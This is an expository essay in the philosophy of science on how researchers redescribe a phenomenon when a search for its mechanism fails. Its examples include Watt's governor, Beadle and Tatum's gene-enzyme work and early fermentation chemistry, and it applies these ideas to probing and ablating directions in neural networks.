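# Redescribing a Phenomenon After a Failed Localization

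## Phenomena, mechanisms and localization

To explain what a system does, scientists often look for the part that does it. Biologists have looked for the agent of fermentation, and neuroscientists for the brain region responsible for speech. Sometimes they find no such part. One of several possible responses is redescription, in which researchers replace the accepted description of what the system does and search again. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this "reconstituting the phenomena", the title of a chapter in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), their book on how biologists find mechanisms. The same issue now arises for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because researchers have looked in them for single mechanisms that produce behaviors such as refusing a request.

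Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, illustrates redescribing a phenomenon with a 2004 proposal about vision by the philosophers Robert Cummins, Pierre Poirier and Martin Roth. A neuroscientist who assumes that vision has one job, to build a conscious three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, will look in the brain for the parts of "the visual system" and ask what each adds to the picture. Cummins, Poirier and Roth suggested that most of the parts add nothing to it. On their proposal, the brain has a loose collection of visual modules that work more or less independently, and most of them run quick loops from perception to action, such as one that might guide a hand to a cup. If they are right, the search for each module's contribution to the picture was bound to fail, and neuroscientists need to explain a number of separate visual tasks instead.

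### Data and phenomena

Scientists usually explain something other than the data they record. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, showed this with the melting point of lead. One standard method is to put powdered lead in a thin tube, attach a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes color. However thin the tube, some space remains between the lead and the sensor, and the observer may notice the change a little late. Repeated readings of the same sample therefore differ slightly, even when the equipment works properly.

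Suppose four thermometer readings are 327.2, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.8 degrees Celsius. Their mean is 327.5, which matches none of the readings. It is still a good estimate of the true melting point if the small disturbances act independently, are roughly equal in size, push readings up as often as down, and add together. The standard error, which measures the precision of the estimate, is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number, here 0.26/√4, or 0.13 degrees.

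The four readings are data. They are evidence for the melting point, which is a phenomenon, meaning a stable, repeatable occurrence that scientists set out to explain. A theory of the structure of lead can explain why the metal melts near 327 degrees, but not why the third reading was 327.6, because that depended on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer, the observer's eye and many other factors.

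Phenomena are also less tied to one instrument than data are. The main example in Woodward's *Data and Phenomena* (1989) is the weak neutral current, a kind of interaction between particles. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found evidence for it in photographs of tracks in a bubble chamber, while physicists at an American laboratory found it in patterns of discharge from electronic detectors. The two sets of data looked nothing alike. Woodward adds that a real phenomenon should become easier to detect as methods improve. When an effect fades with better controls, as in parapsychology, there was probably no phenomenon to find a mechanism for.

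A redescription changes what researchers say about the phenomenon. It can leave every recorded datum as it was.

### Characterizing a phenomenon

A characterization describes a phenomenon by stating its features and the conditions that bring it about or block it. This account comes from the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden, and *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena* (Colaço, 2020) builds on it. The features are whatever regularly occurs together when the phenomenon occurs. Precipitating conditions are the sets of conditions sufficient to produce it, and there may be many such sets. Inhibiting conditions are those under which it fails to occur.

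A steam engine can serve as the example from here on. James Watt's engine turned a heavy flywheel, and the load on such an engine changes whenever someone connects or disconnects a machine that it drives. A device called a governor kept the speed steady. (Many lawnmower engines have a governor that works on a similar principle.) An onlooker who has never seen inside the engine can still characterize what it does:

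- **Features:** the flywheel turns at close to a certain speed, and when the load changes, the speed shifts briefly and then settles.
- **Precipitating conditions:** the boiler is up to pressure, the steam supply is open, and the load stays within the engine's range.
- **Inhibiting conditions:** the pressure drops too far, or the load is more than the engine can drive at full steam.

This list does not include the governor. A characterization describes what happens and when, but not how. It can still be wrong. Colaço calls a characterization accurate to the extent that the features it lists occur together and the conditions it lists match those under which researchers observe the phenomenon. Researchers can check both without opening the engine.

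A good description may allow exact prediction without explaining anything. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which uses circles upon circles to predict where a planet will appear in the night sky but does not explain why the planet moves. Similarly, explaining why an engine runs at a steady speed requires looking inside it.

### Mechanisms and how researchers take them apart

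Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Others omit the word "function" because some mechanisms serve no purpose, but all agree that a mechanism consists of parts and their operations, organized so that together they produce a phenomenon.

In Watt's engine, a spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outward. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that the valve begins to close as they rise and opens again as they fall. The engine therefore gets less steam when it runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. This effect depends on how the parts are connected as well as on the parts themselves. If the linkage were reversed, the same parts would make the engine race or stall.

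To discover such an arrangement, researchers decompose the system, physically or in thought. Structural decomposition divides it into parts: flywheel, spindle, arms, linkage and valve. Functional decomposition divides its activity into component operations: responding to the speed, passing the response on and altering the flow of steam. Most ways of dividing a system are useless for explanation. If one sawed the engine into equal cubes, no cube would perform an operation that helps explain the speed. Researchers look for "working parts", Craver's term for parts that perform such operations.

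Localization assigns an operation to the part that performs it. In a steam engine's governor, for example, the arms respond to the engine's speed and the valve alters the flow of steam. When the part and the operation have been identified independently, a match between them is evidence that both are real. A failure to match them casts doubt on one or the other. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example of a part that came into doubt is the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells. Biologists had suspected since the nineteenth century that it might be an artifact of the way they prepared their samples. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was, and produced similar-looking structures from materials much like those used in staining. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them into small packages for secretion. Once biologists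 could assign the structure an operation, serious doubts about its existence ended.

### Direct and complex localization

The simplest hypothesis, direct localization, assigns a whole activity to a single part without first breaking it down. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) begins its account of how such research develops with this case. "The governor keeps the speed steady" is also a direct localization. It is true, and a mechanic can use it to decide which part to inspect when the engine's speed is out of control, but it explains little because it leaves open how the governor keeps the speed steady.

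In complex localization, researchers first break the activity down into component operations, then assign these to different parts. In the mid-twentieth century, cell biologists divided cellular respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food, into three major operations. They placed one in the cytoplasm, one in the interior of the mitochondrion, and one in the folds of its inner membrane. Bechtel and Richardson call a system integrated when later operations also feed back on earlier ones. The governed engine is an integrated system because the valve affects the flywheel and the flywheel, through the arms, affects the valve.

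Critics of brain research often argue against direct localization and think they have refuted localization in general. Ylikoski replies that complex localization requires much less than they suppose. The parts that carry out an activity need not be adjacent, a part may serve several activities, and the processing need not be linear. He also defends starting with the crude hypothesis, and on this view a failed direct localization may be more valuable than a successful one. When a simple claim fails, researchers can see fairly clearly what was wrong with it, but a complicated claim can fail in so many ways that they learn little from the failure.

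When a localization fails, the proposed operations are usually the first thing to revise. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computer program for the same job, which would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and move the valve. Someone who looked for these steps in Watt's engine would not find a part that does the comparing. Van Gelder concluded that the governor does not divide into task-performing components. Bechtel disagrees, and he seems to have the better argument, because each part of the governor has its own job and one can say what would go wrong without it. These jobs differ from the ones an engineer would have listed in advance. "Arms swing outward" belongs to a different vocabulary from "the speed is too high", and an explanation has to connect the two. In this case researchers would need a new functional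 decomposition but could keep their characterization of the phenomenon.

### Near-decomposability

All of this assumes that one can study the parts more or less separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) made this assumption precise. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. This rate is large for neighboring cubicles in the same room, at most some small value ε for neighbors on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall.

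Suppose the temperatures start out very uneven. After several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is then enough to follow the temperature of the whole building.

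Simon also had a reason to expect systems of this kind in nature. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts. Each time one of them adds a part, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins them into larger units, while Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora completes about nine in ten of the units he begins, whereas Tempus completes 44 of every million watches he begins and loses far more work at each interruption. Although Hora has to make 111 assemblies per watch, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. By the same reasoning, organisms made of stable units are the ones that have had time to evolve. Simon did not take the figure seriously as an estimate for biology. Even if the argument is sound, it only supports expecting units of some sort, which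 may not correspond to the operations a researcher has in mind.

A densely connected system can still be decomposable. Bechtel cites a model of macaque vision with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. The regions still appear to do different things, with some processing color and others shape or movement. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and Ylikoski treats it as a working assumption that only repeated attempts at explanation can test. If the assumption fails for some system, it is an open question whether people could understand how that system works.

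### Why the description comes first

A mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), something is part of the mechanism if it is relevant to the phenomenon. For example, an engine's whistle is central to the mechanism of the engine's noise but is not part of the mechanism that keeps its speed steady. Researchers have no basis for including or excluding the whistle until they specify which phenomenon they mean.

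The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar point about his own field. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) recount that Marr thought vision researchers had become preoccupied with the properties of cells, and that he asked them to state first what information-processing task the cells were performing. Shagrir and Bechtel regard this step as a key component of the search for mechanisms, and one that philosophers had not analyzed sufficiently.

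The description also narrows the field of candidates, since, as Craver observes, fewer models can fit a richer and more fine-grained description. If we know only that the engine's speed stays roughly steady, the explanation could be a heavy flywheel, which smooths out brief disturbances, a governor, or a worker with a hand on the valve. If the speed also remains steady for hours after a lasting increase in load, the flywheel alone can't explain it, because it only stores energy and would slow down as the energy ran out. If the engine behaves the same way with nobody in the room, that rules out the worker too.

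A detailed description can rule out wrong candidates, but it can also rule out the right one if it is mistaken. Suppose the onlooker has coarse instruments and describes the engine as always returning to *exactly* the same speed, whatever the load. Any mechanism that fits this description must keep adjusting the valve for as long as the speed is off target. The onlooker opens the engine and looks for a part that does this, but finds none.

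A simple governor of Watt's type has no part that keeps the engine at exactly the same speed under every load. Each position of the arms goes with one opening of the valve. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. It does so only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only at a lower speed. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. Better measurements of the speed would have shown this without any study of the governor's parts. Once the description includes this drop in speed, the arms, linkage and valve account for everything the engine does, and no further part is needed.

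In both failures, someone searches for a part and does not find it. With van Gelder's program the error was in the list of operations, but here it is in the description of the phenomenon, so further decomposition would not have fixed it. Ylikoski also allows for this possibility, since the first account of a system usually comes from common sense and earlier theories, which may have got its boundaries or activities wrong.

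### Directions in a neural network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that research on the inner workings of artificial neural networks should also begin by characterizing a phenomenon, and that careful study of a model's behavior is part of the search for its mechanisms. Structural decomposition is harder than it looks because a network's obvious parts, such as its neurons (simple computing units), often don't match any single meaningful role. Many researchers therefore look for more abstract parts.

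When a network processes a sentence, each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. We can treat the activations of a layer with 4,000 neurons as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in this space that researchers propose as the carrier of some piece of information, and it usually involves many neurons. The claim that a certain direction carries information about which language a sentence is in is a proposed localization, and the direction is the part.

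A simple way to find a candidate is the difference of means. Collect the activations **a**₁ … **a**ₙ for *n* sentences that have a property and **b**₁ … **b**ₘ for *m* sentences that lack it, and subtract one average from the other:

**d** = (1/*n*) Σ **a**ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ **b**ⱼ

Suppose a toy layer has two neurons. Three French sentences give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three English sentences give (0, 5), (1, 4) and (2, 6), with mean (1, 5). The French mean minus the English mean is **d** = (4, −3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is **u** = (0.8, −0.6).

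A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Training normally chooses the weights, which may differ from the difference of means, but this example uses **u**. The weighted sums are 2.6, 2.2 and 3.6 for the French sentences and −3.0, −1.6 and −2.0 for the English ones. A threshold of 0.3, halfway between the two averages, separates them perfectly. A new sentence with activations (3, 2) scores 1.2, so the probe classifies it as French.

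The probe's success shows that the information can be read from the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the network's output. Steering does this by adding a multiple of the direction. For example, adding **d** once to the English activation (1, 4) gives (5, 1), which scores 3.4, well inside the French range. If the network then continues the sentence in French, the direction causally influences the language of the output.

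Ablation removes the direction. One subtracts from an activation **h** whatever part of it lies along **u**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**) **u**

The French activation (5, 3) scores 2.2, so subtracting 2.2 × (0.8, −0.6) leaves (3.24, 4.32). The same procedure turns the English activation (1, 4) into (2.28, 3.04). Both now score zero, so this probe can no longer tell them apart. If the network still answers French sentences in French, it must have another way to determine the language of the sentence, and the direct localization has failed, however accurate the probe was. If the network starts to confuse the two languages, it was relying at least partly on the direction. That result alone would not show that the direction does nothing else, or that "the language of a sentence" is the best description of what it carries.

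## What researchers can do when a localization fails

Suppose researchers ablate the direction that seemed to carry the language of a sentence, and the network still answers French sentences in French. The result counts against their proposal but does not show what was wrong with it. They had assumed that the ablation worked, that they had picked the right direction, that tracking the language is a single operation, that separate parts of the network do separate jobs, and that "it answers in the language of the question" correctly describes what the network does. They can drop any one of these assumptions and keep others, or they can stop looking for parts.

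| Response | What it might mean for the network | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the method | The researchers estimated the direction from too few sentences, so the ablation removed only some of it | The phenomenon, the operation and the part |
| Look for a different part | A direction in another layer carries the language | The phenomenon and the operation |
| Break the activity into finer operations | One part recognizes French words and another selects French words for the answer | The phenomenon, and the assumption that separate parts do separate jobs |
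| Accept an integrated or distributed mechanism | Many parts contribute, and what each one does depends on the others | The phenomenon, and the search for a mechanism |
| Give up mechanistic explanation | Researchers predict the language of the answer from the input alone | The phenomenon |
| Redescribe the phenomenon | The network continues in whatever language came last, which is usually the language of the question | The data, and sometimes the part |

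If the new description in the last row is right, a French question that ends with an English quotation should get an English answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network.

Bechtel and Richardson use flow charts to present their advice on these choices in *Discovering Complexity*. The charts appear near the end of the chapters on complex localization, integrated mechanisms and reconstituted phenomena. These chapters come in order of how much researchers have to revise, from the list of operations, to the idea that the parts work independently, to the phenomenon itself.

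### Why a failure can be informative

Ylikoski prefers to start with simple localizations because their failures are easier to learn from. *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of Bechtel and Richardson's book, gives a reason why such failures are informative. Scientists cannot test every possible explanation, so they use heuristics, shortcuts that narrow a search by assuming something about the answer. One of the chapter's examples is BACON, a computer program that looked for laws in tables of measurements. Its early versions searched only for constant values and linear relations. That was enough to recover Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, from Boyle's own data, but the program would miss any law it could not represent in those forms.

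A heuristic fails systematically, in the cases where its assumption is false. Localization assumes that an activity results from a few operations that interact very little. When a localization fails, researchers have reason to suspect an interaction or outside influence they left out, and they know roughly where to look for it, but only if the experiment was sound.

### Responses that keep the description

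Researchers can often reasonably doubt the experiment, because a system that works smoothly reveals little about what its parts do. Simon compared such a system to a bridge, which drivers experience as just a level surface until it is overloaded. Researchers therefore inhibit or stimulate a part and watch what changes, but Bechtel and Richardson warn that either kind of experiment can mislead. They borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. If a radio starts to hum when someone removes a resistor, it does not follow that the resistor was a hum suppressor.

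The opposite error is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it has no effect. Many biological systems compensate for damage. Cells have enzymes that repair their DNA, so an experimenter who damages the DNA may see no change. Bechtel and Richardson recommend combining several ways of inhibiting a part. This also makes it harder to keep blaming the method for a failed localization, since it would be a strange coincidence if several unrelated techniques all missed the same part.

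If the method holds up, researchers may have assigned the operation to the wrong part. Bechtel and Richardson call this false localization. The system divides into components, but not the ones researchers proposed. The right ones may be at the same level or a different one.

Scientists often respond to a failure by doing nothing, which is not always foolish. Early geneticists placed the control of heredity in the cell nucleus. Considerable evidence that some traits pass only through the mother pointed to the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, but most geneticists treated this evidence as irrelevant. (Biologists now know that mitochondria, which lie in the cytoplasm, carry genes of their own.) Astronomers likewise knew about the deviations in Mercury's orbit long before the theory of relativity explained them, and largely ignored them.

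Researchers can also divide the activity into smaller operations. Ylikoski describes continuing until the operations are simple enough to match with parts. But a list of operations can be wrong without being too coarse. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete set of chemical transformations for animal nutrition from the composition of food and waste. He assumed that animals only break substances down. The physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that they also build up substances they need. Liebig would not have found this missing operation by dividing the breakdown process more finely.

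Sometimes no list of separate operations will do, because what each part does depends on what the others are doing. Researchers then have to accept an integrated mechanism, and they pay for it in complexity. Bechtel and Richardson illustrate the cost with a calculation by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose a geneticist wants to predict the genetic makeup of a population and considers *n* places on the chromosomes, each with *a* possible variants of a gene. If organisms inherit the variants at different places independently, it is enough to track how common each variant is. The frequencies at each place add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the geneticist needs

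*n*(*a* − 1)

numbers. If organisms tend to inherit certain variants together, the geneticist has to track every combination, which takes

*a*ⁿ − 1

numbers. With six places and two variants at each, the count rises from 6 to 63. With five variants at each, it rises from 24 to 15,624. People reason badly about more than a few interacting variables, so it makes sense to try the independent version first, even when it may be false.

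In a distributed mechanism, a network of simple, similar units can perform a task even though no group of units within it has its own function. Bechtel and Richardson discuss such networks in a late chapter of *Discovering Complexity* and still count explanations of them as mechanistic.

Others would give up on mechanisms of this kind, or at least on the usual way of finding them. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, a follow-up to a 2013 paper by Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero, argues that most complex biological systems have features that violate both localization and decomposition. A part does different things in different contexts, and constraints on the whole system shape what happens inside it. On this view, researchers might do better to describe how the whole system changes over time, for example with differential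 equations.

Bechtel had already argued, in *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001), that such descriptions build on decomposition rather than compete with it. This seems right for many cases, since someone has to find out what the variables in an equation about a living system measure. It does not follow that every system can be decomposed. Ylikoski gives more practical reasons for keeping the strategy. Brain researchers already have enough evidence to reject the extreme view that the brain is an undivided whole, and nobody has a good idea of how to study a system that is one.

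### From visible traits to chemical reactions

Redescription changes the account of what the system does, whereas everyone in that dispute can agree on that account. Bechtel and Richardson discuss this response in "Reconstituting the Phenomena", a chapter mostly about genetics. They argue that the description of a phenomenon guides the search for a model to explain it, and that the model then changes what scientists think they have to explain.

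Classical genetics was a theory of how traits pass from parents to offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his coworkers developed most of it between 1910 and about 1930, using the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They could attribute the difference between a fly with bright-red eyes and one with the normal, darker eyes to different versions of a gene. This explained the difference in eye color, but not how a fly makes eye pigment. *Reduction and classical genetics* (1998) points out that Mendel's rules did not cover how the hereditary factors produce traits.

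Geneticists also could not trace eye color in *Drosophila* to a single gene. By the mid-1930s they knew of some 26 genes that affected it.

The geneticists George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi wanted to know how genes act on development. In his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle (1958) recalls that the animals embryologists knew best were poor subjects for genetics, and vice versa. In Paris in 1935, he and Ephrussi tried to grow fly tissue in culture. When that went badly, they switched to transplanting the buds of future eyes from one larva into another. A noted authority on flies at the Sorbonne told them that the prospects were terrible, but they eventually produced a fly with three eyes.

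They had a clue from Alfred Sturtevant, who had studied flies that were part male and part female. In some of these, a small patch of eye tissue carried a mutation called vermilion, which usually makes eyes bright red, but the patch looked normal. Some substance seemed to have spread into it from the surrounding tissue. Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted vermilion eyes into normal larvae, and the eyes developed normal color. They then tried the mutants for all 26 genes. Only one other, cinnabar, clearly behaved the same way.

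Vermilion and cinnabar eyes look alike because both have the bright-red pigment of a normal eye but lack the brown one. To find out whether they lacked the same substance, Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted eyes between the two mutants. If they did, neither host could supply it, and both transplanted eyes should stay bright red. If they lacked two unrelated substances, each host could supply what the other's eye was missing, and both eyes should become normal. Neither prediction came true. A vermilion eye became normal in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar eye stayed bright red in a vermilion host.

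Their explanation was a chain of reactions. With V and C for the two unknown substances, it runs:

precursor → V → C → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the reaction that makes V, and the cinnabar mutation blocks the reaction that turns V into C. A cinnabar host makes V but can't convert it to C, so V accumulates. A vermilion eye in that host takes up the V and makes C, then pigment, from it. A vermilion host has no V to make C from, so it can't supply the C that a cinnabar eye needs.

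Only one of the 26 genes blocked the first reaction, and only one blocked the second. This suggested to them that a single gene might determine a single enzyme, the protein that makes a particular reaction happen. Chemists later identified V as kynurenine and C as 3-hydroxykynurenine.

Identifying the substances was slow, and Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum, who had joined him at Stanford in 1937, expected it to be equally slow for most other traits. So they decided to start with reactions that chemists already understood and look for mutations that blocked them, rather than start with a visible trait and look for the chemistry behind it.

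They chose the bread mold *Neurospora*, which Morgan's student Carl Lindegren had already studied genetically. It grows on salts, sugar and one vitamin, biotin, so it must make its other vitamins and its amino acids for itself. The experiment, which they began in 1940, had six steps:

1. They irradiated asexual spores to cause mutations.
2. They crossed the irradiated mold with a strain of the opposite mating type and isolated the sexual spores that resulted.
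3. They grew each spore separately on a medium rich in vitamins and amino acids. A mold that could no longer make one of these substances could still live on the supply.
4. They moved a little of each culture to the minimal medium. A strain that failed to grow there had lost the ability to make something in the richer medium.
5. They tried partial supplements until they knew which substance the strain needed.
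6. They crossed the mutant with the original strain, to see whether a mutation in one gene was responsible.

Beadle and Tatum were so worried about becoming discouraged that they prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th spore gave a strain that needed vitamin B6, and the 1,085th gave one that needed vitamin B1. They vowed to go on until they had ten mutants, and soon had dozens.

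The last step is easy in *Neurospora* because all the products of one round of sexual cell division stay together in a sac of eight spores. If the parents differ in one relevant gene, four spores inherit the mutant version and four inherit the normal one, which is what Beadle and Tatum found. If the strain had carried two mutations in independent genes, each enough to stop growth, some sacs would have contained six or eight mutant spores.

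Researchers now described the phenomenon as a gene's control of a chemical reaction rather than a difference in how organisms look, although they still held the gene responsible. The new description also restored a simple match between gene and phenomenon, because a single gene seemed to be responsible for each reaction, though not for eye color.

Beadle's own account supports the thesis that models change what scientists try to explain. He said that the idea of one gene for one enzyme came from the work on flies, and that he and Tatum designed the *Neurospora* experiment around it. He rejected the common belief that the idea came from the experiment's results.

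The model alone was not enough to change the phenomenon geneticists studied. The physician Archibald Garrod had proposed much the same idea decades earlier. He studied alcaptonuria, an inherited condition in which urine turns black in air, and concluded that patients lack the enzyme that breaks down a certain acid because they lack the normal form of a gene. Geneticists mostly ignored him. Beadle, who did not know of Garrod's work during the fly experiments, later judged that he and Tatum had added little in principle. Their contribution was a way to produce such defects almost at will. Geneticists took up the new phenomenon once they had an organism and a technique for studying it.

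The technique also favored cases that fitted the idea. If a mutation stopped growth and no supplement could restore it, the spore would not have grown in the third step, and Beadle and Tatum would never have tested it. Beadle therefore claimed only that the relation held for many genes and reactions, not all. Biologists have since revised the slogan, because some enzymes are made of protein chains from several genes, and one gene can produce several proteins.

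The redescription also left out part of the original question. Beadle and Ephrussi had set out to learn how genes act on development, and studying a mold that can't make vitamin B6 does not show how genes shape an eye or a wing. Visible traits were now treated as the end of a long chain of causes, and the *Neurospora* experiments dealt only with its beginning. The later steps, including the effects of the environment, still needed explaining.

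Genetics had narrowed its question in this way before. As Bechtel and Richardson note, Mendel's ratios acquired their present significance only after geneticists separated their subject from embryology. Both times, researchers gained a tractable problem and put off the question of how an organism gets its form. It is a separate issue whether a theory of enzymes still answers the original question about heredity or a different one.

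### Kinds of redescription

Researchers can change a description in several ways, and most of them occur somewhere in this work on genes.

- Splitting turns one phenomenon into several. Bright-red eyes look like one condition, but a fly can have them because either of two reactions fails. Colaço would object that finding two mechanisms is a reason to re-examine the description and not yet a reason to split it.
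- Merging goes the other way. Black urine, bright-red fly eyes and a mold that needs vitamin B6 have nothing visible in common. Beadle and Tatum could treat all three as the same kind of event, in which a mutation blocks a reaction.
- Moving the system's boundary changes which object the phenomenon belongs to. Eye color seems to be something the eye produces. Beadle and Ephrussi traced the diffusible substances to the fly's fat bodies and its Malpighian tubules, which work rather like kidneys, so the system that produces eye color extends well beyond the eye.
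- Changing the conditions leaves the features alone and corrects the account of when they occur. "A vermilion eye lacks brown pigment" is true in a vermilion fly and false in a normal host. The better description adds that the pigment is missing unless the surrounding tissue supplies V.
- Changing the vocabulary replaces the terms in which scientists state the phenomenon. A breeder can sort flies by eye color without any chemistry, but needs chemistry even to state that a fly fails to make kynurenine.
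- Discarding removes the phenomenon from the list of things to explain.

Memory transfer is a well-known discarded phenomenon. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that untrained animals given material from trained animals' bodies, such as brain extracts, could acquire what the trained animals had learned. Colaço (2018), in *Rip it up and start again*, connects the rejection of this idea with researchers' failure to replicate the results reliably and to rule out other causes. A search for the molecule that carried the memory would have failed too, and trying a different molecule or a finer list of operations would not have helped.

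One change to a description often leads to others. Merging black urine and bright-red eyes into one phenomenon required a chemical vocabulary, because no description of their appearance would fit both. Changes of vocabulary are probably the hardest to evaluate, since the old and new descriptions may not mention the same features. The research on fermentation raises this problem more sharply.

### Finer parts or greater abstraction

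In *Reconstituting Phenomena* (2015), the philosopher Kronfeldner sorts redescriptions by direction. When a trait has too many causes, scientists can move down to finer parts or up to a more abstract phenomenon.

The step from visible traits to enzymes is her main example of moving down. An enzyme is a part of the organism and a more immediate effect of the gene than eye color is. Psychiatric geneticists have made a similar move with schizophrenia. Many genes have some influence on the illness, so researchers study narrower characteristics that contribute to it, such as how patients control their eye movements. They hope that each characteristic has fewer causes and that a gene's effect on it will be easier to detect.

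Moving up means explaining a difference between groups instead of the trait itself. Kronfeldner's example is height. Suppose, with invented figures, that women in a poorly fed population average 155 centimeters and men 167, and that in a well-fed population the averages are 163 and 175. Nutrition and heredity both affect height. But the gap between men and women is 12 centimeters in both populations, so nutrition doesn't affect that gap. Similarly, the genetic difference between the sexes doesn't affect the gap between the well fed and the poorly fed, which is 8 centimeters for both men and women.

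The calculation works because the two influences simply add up. Write a group's average height as

*h* = *b* + *g* + *e*

where *b* is a baseline, *g* the genetic contribution and *e* the contribution of the environment. When we subtract one group's height from another's in the same environment, *b* and *e* cancel and only the difference in *g* remains. If better food added 10 centimeters to men's height and 8 to women's, the gap between the sexes would grow from 12 to 14, and nutrition would be one of its causes after all. Kronfeldner says plainly that the additive case is an idealization.

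She thinks the move explains how people in debates about nature and nurture talk past each other. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama accepted that better nutrition had made people taller since the Middle Ages, but attributed the average height difference between men and women to heredity. These claims are consistent because they concern different phenomena. An anthropologist studying the change since the Middle Ages could likewise ignore genes. Both explanations are simple because each covers only one difference in height, without explaining how a person grows.

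The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that such partial explanations can be put back together. She thinks integrating them would require a single comprehensive account that shows how much each factor contributes. Kronfeldner replies that this asks too much, and the height example supports her. When the influences do not add up, there may be no fact about what share of a person's height comes from genes, but a graph of all four averages still shows how average height changes when either factor changes.

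Classical genetics had already moved up, since it explained differences between flies without explaining how a fly develops. Beadle and Tatum then moved down, and only that move led toward a mechanism. A difference in height can be explained without describing what happens between the gene and the adult, so researchers who move up after a failed localization also stop looking for the parts, at least for a time.

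Both moves can make success too easy. Kronfeldner retells a parable about a king who finds a field full of targets, each with an arrow in the exact center. The archer explains that he shoots first and paints the target afterwards. Kronfeldner argues that scientists do something similar when they begin with a cause they know how to study and then adjust the phenomenon until that cause explains it. She does not object to this, as long as everyone remembers that the result is partial.

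The *Neurospora* work fits the parable in one respect, because Beadle and Tatum picked reactions that they could test with supplements. But after choosing those reactions, they and others kept testing the link between genes and enzymes. The crosses might have shown that the deficiencies came from several genes at once. Mutations that arose separately and disabled the same enzyme might have been scattered across the chromosomes. By 1958 Beadle could point to a number of cases in which such mutations all lay in one small stretch of genetic material.

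## Fermentation and the change in what was to be explained

Beadle and Tatum deliberately changed the phenomenon they studied, and did so within a few years. In the study of fermentation, the change is harder to date, and one can reasonably doubt that it happened. Brewers have long known that yeast makes a sweet liquid alcoholic and gives off gas. Biochemists now describe the same process as a way for cells to capture energy. In the about 150 years between the first exact version of the brewers' description and the biochemists' description, chemists repeatedly revised their account of the mechanism. We have to examine that history step by step to tell whether they also revised their account of the phenomenon.

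### Sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide

Antoine Lavoisier published the first balance sheet for fermentation in 1789, and Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, reprints it. By Lavoisier's figures, 95.9 pounds of cane sugar gave 57.7 pounds of alcohol, 35.3 of carbon dioxide and 2.5 of acetic acid, or 95.5 pounds in all. His analyses were poor. He put the carbon in the sugar at 26.8 pounds when it was really 40.4, but his errors happened to cancel and his conclusion was nearly right. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac later showed that almost the whole weight of the sugar reappears in the alcohol and the carbon dioxide. For glucose, a simple sugar, the equation in modern symbols is:

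C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Each side of the equation has six carbon atoms, twelve hydrogen atoms and six oxygen atoms. 100 grams of glucose give about 51 grams of alcohol and 49 grams of carbon dioxide.

Even this equation simplifies the data. Louis Pasteur found in 1860 that alcohol and carbon dioxide accounted for only about 95 percent of the sugar, and that the rest went into glycerol, succinic acid, cellulose and other substances. Justus Liebig, his main opponent, attributed the glycerol and succinic acid to separate reactions, so the equation could still describe fermentation proper.

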